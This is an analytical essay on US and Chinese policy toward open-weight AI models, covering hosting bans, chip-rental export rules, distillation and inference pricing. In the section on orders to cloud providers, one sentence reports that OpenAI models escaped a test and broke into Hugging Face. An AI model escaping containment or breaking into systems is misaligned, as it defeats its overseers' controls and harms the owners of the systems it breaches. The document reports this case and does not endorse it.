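Last year the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Hosts now often leave that risk with the customer. Microsoft says in documentation quoted by Just Security that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Customers must assess those models' safety themselves. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that some hosts may offer contractual protections and established security controls.

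Nobody can honestly guarantee that a large language model is secure, so this rule could work like a ban on hosting. A big cloud company would have the most to lose in a lawsuit and might be the first to stop offering K3. A small host with few assets might take the risk, leaving customers with a weaker supplier and little to recover if something went wrong. The White House would also need existing legal authority for the order, because a president alone can't change the law on when one private company must compensate another.

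A rule that applied only to companies selling access to K3 would not cover a company that runs it only for itself. This exemption would help large firms more than start-ups. A big insurer could afford to rent the chips K3 needs, but most small companies could not. Start-ups would have to use smaller open models, pay for a closed one, or find a host abroad.

A government can also issue an official warning, which is not binding. Last year, the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered one about threats from Chinese AI laboratories, to discourage American companies from using their technology. It could have been effective with companies that have cautious security departments or customers. If an insurer ignored the warning and then suffered a breach, for example, its lawyers would have to explain why it had done so. Congress can apply similar pressure through investigations.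 ChinaTechNews' *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) reported a joint inquiry by two House committees in July into American companies' use of Chinese models.

Warnings take few resources to issue and are easy to reverse, but officials can issue them without showing much evidence. A company has little opportunity to challenge a warning in court, even if it loses customers as a result.

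### Orders to cloud providers and download sites

A government with the legal power could order hosts to stop running a model, or order sites such as Hugging Face to remove its weights. A bipartisan House bill from July would create a similar power, letting the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

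The incident behind the bill involved OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI controls the machines its closed models run on, so one order to OpenAI could stop them. Many companies can host K3, so the government would have to order each of them separately to stop. Such orders would miss private servers and could not bind a foreign host with no American business.

Removing the weights from Hugging Face would make K3 less convenient to get, especially for people who don't know where else to look, but copies would remain elsewhere. Hugging Face would also have to decide how to treat compressed and fine-tuned versions under other names. Ordering a download site to remove weights would interfere with publication more directly than a rule on hosting would, so it would raise more of the free-speech questions that a publication licence raises.

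### What Washington has considered since 2025

Senator Josh Hawley made the broadest proposal on January 29, 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled American technology stocks. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) would have banned the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also have banned exports of AI technology to China and joint research with Chinese organisations.

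TechInformed (2025) interpreted the import ban as covering downloads of models such as R1. Someone who wilfully broke the ban could have faced up to 20 years in prison. TechInformed also linked the ban to fines of $100 million for companies, but those fines were for doing forbidden research. The ban covered importing Chinese models but not having or using them, so Americans could apparently have downloaded every existing one during the 180 days and kept running it. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would harm the American technical dominance it was supposed to protect. Congress did not pass it.

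During 2025 the Trump administration considered four less sweeping measures: Entity List designations, the security warning, the hosting order and supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Commerce circulated draft rules inside the government, but Axios' sources say officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four measures. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the release of K3 revived the efforts. Axios reported that momentum for a ban was growing again, but that the administration could get American companies to drop Chinese models without one. One source called the process "slower and more durable", citing purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use the models.

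In late July the administration began to treat distillation as a separate issue from open weights, defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that steal American technology through distillation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported. This distinction gives officials a reason to punish Moonshot without opposing open weights, but an Entity List designation would leave K3 available.

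The New York Times reported that in August the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's summary, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI, however, had publicly signed the letter opposing them. Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models, which might help explain why it had not acted.

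By mid-October the government had imposed no such bans and had added no one to the Entity List over distillation. Officials instead targeted the chips Chinese developers need to build models. On November 16 Commerce restricted remote access to American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Eight days later it added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six other companies to the Entity List. But ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to the suspected diversion of chips to China, not to any model. The main active proposals to restrict use are the purchasing bans in Congress.

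### Can a government keep companies from using a model that anyone can download?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in June 2026 that a government can keep companies from using a model even if it can't stop downloads. This seems right for most large companies. The insurer, for example, has auditors, regulators and shareholders. If the law clearly banned using K3, the insurer's lawyers would almost certainly tell it to stop, and the money saved on claims letters would rarely be worth the risk of prosecution. A ban would be even easier to enforce against cloud companies because they advertise the models they sell.

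Just Security warns that a rush to ban Chinese models "is bound to fail" because nobody can recall the weights from people's machines. That is a serious obstacle to keeping K3 away from criminals but much less of one to keeping it out of banks and hospitals, and the same essay also recommends restrictions on hosting. A use restriction can therefore reduce ordinary commercial use while doing very little about deliberate misuse, so a government would have trouble justifying one mainly as a way to stop hackers.

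In an essay for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, a start-up's improved version of one, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Lawmakers could write the answers into the rule. If they exempted local servers, large firms could keep using K3 while start-ups lost their hosts. If they exempted improved versions, small changes might suffice to escape the ban. If they covered all three cases, the government would need to trace the origins of models throughout the American software industry.

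Schnapper-Casteras wants the government to regulate "conduct, not code". For example, it could prosecute people who use fraudulent accounts to distil models, and decline to buy products it distrusts without stopping private companies, such as the insurer, from using them. This approach would not address a hidden flaw in a model that many companies use, because the harm could occur before there was any bad conduct to punish.

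Another objection is that restrictions would hurt American companies. The Atlantic Council essay cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The figure comes from a group campaigning against restrictions, and it covers all open models, not just Chinese ones. Still, it suggests that a broad rule would affect many small companies whose foreign competitors could keep using the models.

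Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban on Chinese models to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese carmakers gained ground abroad. The tariffs have kept most Chinese cars out of the American market, which supports Mollick's view on enforcement, but cars have to pass through a port, while anyone can copy K3 over the internet. The comparison is more useful as a warning that an American rule could succeed at home and still leave other markets to Chinese developers.

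### Testing before restricting

The Just Security essay proposes that the government test Chinese models and publish the results before it restricts any of them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the testing, ideally with allied governments. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. Its joint assessment of K3 with the British was much faster. The essay estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

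Commerce would then work with developers on standards for risks such as hidden backdoors and how easily an attacker can hijack a model. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first. Agencies could later write them into contracts, as they did with an earlier standard for protecting sensitive government information. Finally, Commerce could use the test results to write a supply-chain rule banning particular models for particular uses. For example, the rule might ban a model from power stations but still let the insurer use it for letters.

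This plan is much better than banning models based on their country of origin. Companies could see the evidence and dispute it, and the government would have a stronger case in court. Cloud companies would also have a reason to check the models they sell. Few have publicly claimed to check Chinese ones.

One problem with the proposed standards is that they would measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as security flaws. Chinese models repeat Beijing's positions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a company building a history tutor should know that. But a ban based partly on a model's political answers would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than one based on a backdoor. The essay also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. If officials start with that expectation, Beijing can easily call the tests protectionism.

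The plan would also treat American and Chinese models differently at the last step. The standards are supposed to apply to every model, but Commerce can use its supply-chain powers only against technology linked to foreign adversaries. If K3 and Amazon's Ergo failed the same security test, Commerce could ban companies from hosting K3 but would need a different law to ban them from hosting Ergo.

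## Could fewer open-weight models appear without a ban on release?

The supply of open-weight models could shrink even if no government banned their release. Chinese laboratories could lose access to the chips they train on or the closed models they learn from. Developers anywhere could keep their best models closed, and Beijing could stop its own companies from publishing. There were signs of all four by November 2026.

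### The American rule on rented chips

According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's recent generation, which they access through offshore partners. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia owns the chips, and a laboratory in Beijing rents them over the internet. Export law was hard to apply to this arrangement because the chips never enter China and cloud computing falls outside the export rules.

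The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the rental. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a licence before it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

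The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule therefore allows enough rented computing power to serve K3 to customers or run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a few months. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several sites that function as one.

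Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions. Tang reports that overseas data centres with Chinese customers must also identify their end users. Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence too, though sales to many American-owned buyers are exempt.

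Press reports say that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model will be late. The rule could explain the delays, but laboratories postpone models for many reasons. The deadline for existing data centres is still more than two months away, though some operators may have cut off Chinese customers early to protect their future chip supply.

The rule probably won't end Chinese releases, because large models can be trained on Chinese-made chips. In June the Chinese delivery company Meituan published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had trained entirely on more than 50,000 of these chips (Trivium China, 2026). Engineers told the Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so training this way is slower and more expensive.

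The shortage of chips may also encourage developers to publish their models, as Kyle Chan suggested. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Chinese developers responded to the controls by making their models more efficient and trying to gain users, and many kept their models open for that purpose. The November rule will therefore most likely lead to fewer or weaker Chinese models, with most of them still open.

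### Measures against distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Closed developers can respond by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and warning one another about the patterns they find. If Chinese laboratories depend on distillation to stay close to the frontier, these measures should make their next models worse.

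There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains everything. DeepSeek's share of the alleged exchanges with Claude is tiny. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would have produced about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the text Moonshot used to train K2. That comparison understates their value, since developers use such data late in training, when a small set of good examples can teach a model a lot. But as the programmer Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, distillation works well only if the developer already has a strong base model. Claude's answers can't supply the chips and engineering needed to make one.

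Countermeasures also can't prevent all distillation. Anyone can distil K3 or GLM-5.3 on private machines without an account, so a laboratory that loses access to Claude can still train on the outputs of open models. It would lose only what closed models can do and open ones can't yet, and nobody has measured how much that is worth. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) considers both the effectiveness and the cost of distillation unresolved in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*.

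### Why a developer might close its best model

A developer can also make its models less open without government pressure. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a business decision involving two companies. A developer has a general model with performance α₀ and chooses its openness level ω, which ranges from near 0 for a closed service to 1 for a model that is entirely public and free of conditions. A second company, such as a start-up that builds claims software for insurers, then improves the model to performance α₁. For simplicity, the revenue from the finished product is also α₁.

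The developer's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − penalty

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, a share the two companies bargain over, and ε is its gain in reputation from an open one. As the model becomes more open (ω rises), the developer gives up revenue in exchange for reputation. It also pays more to document the model and release it safely (α₀ω), but less to run it for customers (cα₁(1 − ω)), because users take over that work. The penalty, p, applies only if the model is less open than a legal threshold, θ.

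Openness helps the start-up by making the model cheaper to improve. Its best response is to raise performance to:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

The developer of a weak model may accept a smaller share of the revenue because the start-up's work makes the total larger. But the added performance in this formula cannot exceed half a unit, however good the original model is, while the revenue the developer gives up grows with α₀. Above some level of performance, the developer therefore does better by keeping the model closed. This result depends partly on the assumed cost of fine-tuning. If better models were also much easier to improve, developers would have less reason to close them.

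A law can change the decision by penalising closed models. Qiu and colleagues show that the developer stays closed as long as the penalty is less than:

θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and the law sets θ at 0.2. If fine-tuning adds almost nothing, a developer whose model has a performance of 1 will comply once the penalty exceeds about 0.28, but at a performance of 5 the penalty has to exceed about 1.39. A fixed fine that is large enough to make developers open mediocre models may therefore have no effect on the best ones.

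A higher openness threshold requires a higher penalty to make the developer comply. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both the developer and the start-up worse off. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the developer withdraws the model. A moderate threshold can help both companies when the model is weak, because the start-up's improvements are then worth more than the revenue the developer gives up. When the model is stronger, a moderate threshold mostly moves money from the developer to the start-up.

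These results concern laws that reward openness, like the EU's exemption from paperwork for open-source models. A publication ban would instead penalise models that are more open than the legal threshold. By the same reasoning, a developer that wanted to publish would make its model only as open as the law allowed, unless publishing was worth more to it than the penalty. A developer that already kept its model closed wouldn't need to change anything. If the best models tend to be closed anyway, a ban on publishing them would mainly affect developers with an unusual reason to be open. At present those are mostly Chinese companies, which an American ban wouldn't bind.

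### Which developers have closed up

Meta fits the prediction fairly well. It became known for open models with Llama, but has not published the weights of its stronger Muse Spark. It has published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Qiu and colleagues describe the same pattern at Google, whose open models are weaker than its best closed ones. If Meta publishes the next version of Muse Spark, as it plans to, that would be evidence against the prediction.

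Alderson writes that Alibaba has increasingly sold access to new models before publishing them and has kept some variants closed. The French company Mistral has put conditions on commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. K3's licence requires a separate agreement, which is a much heavier condition. Its revenue threshold is a twelfth as high, but it applies only to companies that sell access to models.

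DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licence more permissive. Moonshot and Zhipu have kept publishing the weights of their strongest models, after short delays. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Qiu and colleagues' economic model fits these companies poorly because it includes only one developer. A laboratory's revenue depends on how its model compares with its rivals' models, and K3, though good, was still behind Fable 5. The economic model also assumes that the developer and the start-up have the same running costs. Moonshot was short of chips, unlike American hosts, so openness was worth more to Moonshot than the formula suggests. A laboratory that caught up with the frontier and got enough chips might well close its models.

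Another reason developers may publish is that openness could improve their later models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from the download site Hugging Face to estimate the costs and benefits of openness for a developer. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest to future benefits: other developers build on an open model, its owner learns from their work, and the next model is better and attracts more users. The estimate is preliminary, and Jamison and Yu calibrated the costs to match the choices developers actually made. It is therefore better evidence that something in the long run matters than that learning from users is the whole explanation. Jamison and Yu also cite Habibi (2025), which found that the incentive to publish may fall as a model approaches the frontier. That finding supports the main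 prediction of Qiu and colleagues.

If Jamison and Yu are right that publishing is an investment, developers could quickly stop publishing once they expected a smaller return. If a rule stopped American companies from building on K3, Moonshot would learn less and have fewer future customers. A US restriction on use could therefore reduce publication in China without forbidding it.

### What Beijing might do

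The Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it wants, by legal or other means. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to like it, because open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract money and staff, and undercut the expensive American companies that chip controls are meant to keep ahead.

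In July President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source". Some observers took this as settled policy, but Webster disagrees because Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Heads of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, but they may have been reluctant to tell foreign visitors about any.

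Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need millions of dollars of hardware. An increase in cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems a more likely cause. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected officials to settle on a graded system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

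On October 16 the government proposed something close to this in a draft export control list that would add 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and of large models trained on sensitive state data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. It would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Companies could still export restricted technology if they met the requirements.

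Under the draft, running a model with restricted technology on a computer abroad would count as an export, but using it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to such a model abroad without a licence, but would need one to publish its weights. This would put open models at a disadvantage and make keeping weights unpublished more attractive to a company that was already considering it.

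AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls exclude technology that is already public and that exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The exemption protects K3 and GLM-5.3, but it may not protect their successors, because a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it. The offer of simplified licensing suggests that at least some open releases would need permission. GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking, so a future version would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

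CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October, interprets the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. The shift does seem only potential, because the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the most capable open model yet, on November 4, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Exporters already had to register certain transfers by then, so the interim rules evidently did not prevent that release. The public comment period closed on November 15, and the effect of the final list will depend mostly on how officials define restricted technology and how often they refuse a licence.

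### Was it the ban?

All this makes it hard to measure a ban's effect. Suppose that in January 2027 the United States stopped American companies from hosting Chinese models, and Chinese laboratories published half as many leading models that year as in 2026. Releases might have fallen just as much without the ban, because the deadline for rented chips falls in February, Beijing may have finished its list by then, and several developers were tightening their terms before anyone proposed the ban.

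Looking at which open-weight models disappear would help identify the cause. If Moonshot sells access to a new model but withholds the weights, it evidently had enough chips to train it, so the cause is more likely to be commercial or political. If laboratories that rent chips abroad fall behind while those using Chinese chips keep publishing, the November chip rule is a better explanation. Beijing's controls should mainly affect models that are good at hacking if officials apply the draft narrowly. If American developers stop releasing weights at the same rate as Chinese ones, neither Beijing nor the chip rule can be the main reason.

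The timing of a drop in releases could also help identify its cause. Developers take months to train a model, so a chip shortage should reduce releases gradually, while a company can decide to withhold finished weights in a day. A sudden drop in the week after an American ban would therefore point to decisions about publishing. The ban might not be the direct cause, since Beijing might retaliate in the same week, but it would still have contributed to the drop unintentionally by provoking the retaliation.

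## How do open-weight models affect inference prices today?

How much customers would lose if fewer open-weight models were released depends partly on how much those models hold prices down now. Companies that host the same weights compete, which should push the price of an open model towards the cost of running it. That price may limit what a closed developer can charge for similar work, because its customers could switch. There is good evidence that hosts compete, though less fiercely than they would in a textbook competitive market. There is much weaker evidence that closed developers charge less because of open models.

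### How hosts set prices

A host pays for chips by the hour and sells tokens, so its cost per token depends on how busy the chips are. Suppose a host charges Moonshot's own price for Kimi K3, $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring what it earns on input, it would have to sell about 4.3 million output tokens an hour to cover the $64 an hour that Hyperstack's chips cost. That is nearly 1,200 tokens a second, enough to serve about 36 customers at once at the speed Taboga gives for K3. A busier host can spread the same rent over more tokens and charge less.

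A company that sells access to an open-weight model can be undercut by others that download the same weights. In 2025, 16 hosts sold access to the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, but they all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. The data come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which adds to the price pressure on hosts because its default settings divide requests among a model's hosts partly by price.

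Prices change more often for open models than for closed ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of an open model at a given host changed in 5.5% of weeks, against 1.8% for closed models. Weighted by use, the figures were 10.5% and 0.9%. Open models with more hosts also tend to be cheaper, but the correlation is weak and may arise because small models are both cheap to run and easy to host.

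Competition among hosts has limits, though. Of the open models on OpenRouter in late 2025, 137 had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Hosts of identical weights often charged very different prices. Faster hosts charge more, which explains some of the difference, and some hosts may save money by running the weights at lower numerical precision, which can make the answers worse. Demirer and colleagues also used day-to-day price changes to estimate that a host that raised its price by 10% lost only a little over 10% of its tokens. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, that host would have lost nearly all its tokens.

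K3's licence may also keep its price up. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and if Moonshot charges for it, their prices have to cover that fee as well as the cost of computing.

### The price gap in 2025 and the shift since

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Weighted by use, and counting the cheapest host of each model, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens and open models $0.23. Open models therefore cost 87% less, which makes closed models about eight times as expensive. (MIT Sloan's article on the study mistakenly reports that closed models cost 87% more.) Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's models, the top earners among open ones, brought in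 $76,000.

Differences in quality explain only part of the price gap between open and closed models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal scores on a broader index and still found the open ones 87% to 90% cheaper. Some open models were both better and cheaper than closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue calculate that spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70% if everyone using a closed model had switched when a better, cheaper open one was available.

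For many customers the saving is too small to justify switching. If the insurer's claims letters average 2,000 tokens, a million of them contain 2 billion tokens. Reading them would cost $3,720 at the average closed price and $460 at the average open one. The difference of $3,260 might not pay for an engineer to test the new model on old claims and fix whatever broke. A company that spends millions can save much more. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

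Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving their users. If those users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Open models had a small share of use in 2025, and their users could have moved to cheap closed models such as Google's Flash Lite series. The estimate assumes that closed developers would have kept their prices the same without open competition, so it can't show whether that competition holds those prices down.

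Open models' share has grown a lot since then. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 but only 23% in one week of July. Use of these closed models still nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, while total use grew almost eightfold. The 23% isn't directly comparable with the 80% from 2025, because it leaves out closed models from other developers. But the investor Tunguz divided the traffic into open and closed models in June 2026 and put the closed share at 30.9%, so most of the fall from 80% appears to be real.

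However, if closed models still cost eight times as much per token as open ones, their 23% of tokens would account for about 70% of spending. Programming also makes up about half of OpenRouter's traffic, so token shares could shift a lot if just a few large coding tools switched to a cheaper model.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of a finished task

DeepSeek's R1 made open models look very cheap. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Its general-purpose model, GPT-4o, also cost more than R1, at $2.50 and $10.

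Moonshot priced K3 much closer to its closed rivals. The table shows Taboga's figures from around K3's release in July 2026. Prices are per million tokens, and the evaluation cost is the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis's main index.

| Model | Weights | Input price | Output price | Full evaluation | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
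| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the full evaluation on K3 cost only 29% less, mainly because K3 used so many tokens. It produced about 130 million output tokens across the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Customers pay for all output tokens, including those a model generates while reasoning before it answers.

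Suppose each of the insurer's letters is 1,500 tokens long and Sol uses 1,000 output tokens to process each one. The insurer pays 3.75 cents a letter. If K3 uses twice as many output tokens, the insurer pays 3.45 cents, only 8% less, and waits about a minute for each letter instead of 15 seconds. The delay hardly matters for letters processed overnight, but it would for a customer on the phone.

Taboga concludes that K3 is "a near-frontier model priced like one". Grok 4.5, a closed model, had the lowest evaluation cost in the table, and K3 cost 3.8 times as much to evaluate. Openness is therefore a fairly weak predictor of what a finished task will cost. Evaluation cost is also only a guide, because the hard test questions require much more reasoning than most claims letters.

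Opus 4.8, the closest match for K3 in ability, scored similarly on the index and cost 54% more to evaluate. Anthropic charged twice as much per token for Fable 5, which is more capable than K3, as it did for Opus 4.8. Anthropic set both prices before K3 came out, so K3 can't have caused the difference, though the pattern is what one would expect if open models limited prices only up to their own level of ability.

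### Prices fall mostly because better models arrive

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) follows prices over a much longer period, though its main subject is how quickly models lose their share of revenue. Its data combine OpenRouter's weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026, rebuilt largely from archived pages, with prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, and cover 451 products from 41 developers. Because the tests kept changing, the paper uses the overlaps between them to place all the models on a single scale of capability.

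They estimated that the price of a model with fixed capability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, halving in a little under seven months. But when they followed individual models from one week to the next, prices fell by only 14% a year. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek each raised the low launch price of a popular model.

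The falling price of AI comes mostly from new models. A job that needed a $10 model one year could be done by a $2.90 model the next, but a customer who stayed with the old model would probably still pay about $10. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, which suggests that they took much of the benefit as better models rather than lower prices.

Closed developers in particular rarely change a price once they have set it. Zhang and colleagues found changes in 4.8% of the months in which a closed model was on sale, or about one change every 21 months. New closed models also often launch at their predecessors' prices. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers got a better model for the same money, which is in effect a price cut, though list prices don't show it.

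Developers of open-weight models usually charge more than the cheapest outside host. Zhang and colleagues compared the two prices for 43 open-weight models that their developers also sell. At the median, the developer charged about 3.7 times as much. If the cheapest host only just covers its costs, 73 cents of every dollar the developer charges is above the cost of running the model, a margin of 0.73. The median margin varied widely between developers. It was 0.83 for Alibaba and 0.66 for Mistral, but 0.19 for Moonshot and 0.10 for DeepSeek.

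These margins could be overstated if the cheapest hosts are slow, run degraded versions or sell at a loss to win customers. They also don't directly measure margins at OpenAI or Anthropic, because all 43 models are open. But they suggest that some customers will pay extra to buy from the developer even when other companies serve the same weights. If so, a closed developer could probably also charge more than the cheapest host charges for an equally good open model.

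### How buyers weigh capability against price

How much more a closed developer can charge depends on how customers trade capability against price. Zhang and colleagues estimated this from the models that OpenRouter's customers chose each week. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(model's share ÷ share of the outside option) = θ × capability − λ × ln(price) + other features

The outside option is what customers use instead of the paid models in the study, which here means free versions and the many small models that could not be matched with test scores. θ (theta) is customers' sensitivity to capability, and λ (lambda) is their sensitivity to price. The other features include speed, the developer and whether the weights are open.

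Capability is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely models differ. The main estimate of θ is 2.74, which means a model one standard deviation better than another would have about 15 times its share. With λ at 0.69, halving a model's price would multiply its share by only about 1.6. Customers apparently care much more about a model's capability than its price.

The capability estimate is fairly stable, staying between about 2 and 3.3 across different tests, controls and equation structures. It varies more by type of work, from 3.0 in programming to 0.5 in trivia. A cheap open model should therefore put more pressure on prices for simple work than for programming, where a slightly better model can save hours of fixing code.

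The price estimate is much less reliable, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If λ were 0.69, a developer that raised a price by 10% would lose only about 6% of its tokens. It would earn more revenue while doing less computing, so a profit-seeking developer would keep raising its prices. Since developers don't, either the estimate is too low or they are holding prices down for some other reason, such as winning customers early.

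One likely source of error is that expensive models have advantages the tests don't measure, such as reliability. Customers who pay for reliability then look as if they don't mind high prices. The paper tries to correct for this by treating DeepSeek's releases of V3 and R1 as an outside shock to relative prices. But the same method gave similar results for other eight-week periods in the data, so the results evidently didn't depend on anything specific to DeepSeek.

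Other methods give higher figures. The response when closed developers changed the price of an existing model implied a λ of 0.87, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.49. Working backwards from profit margins gives 1.39 to 1.87, but this relies on the margin of 0.73, which comes from open models. Across all their methods, Zhang and colleagues put λ between 0.69 and about 2.

Values of λ within that range imply very different outcomes for a large price increase. Alderson predicts that if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would switch to open models. If just one developer did this with a model that had a small market share, a λ of 0.69 would mean the model kept about a third of its share and brought in about 65% more revenue. With a λ of 2, it would keep 4% of its share and lose 80% of its revenue. Both calculations stretch the equation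 well beyond ordinary price changes, but they show how little one can conclude from the data about a large increase.

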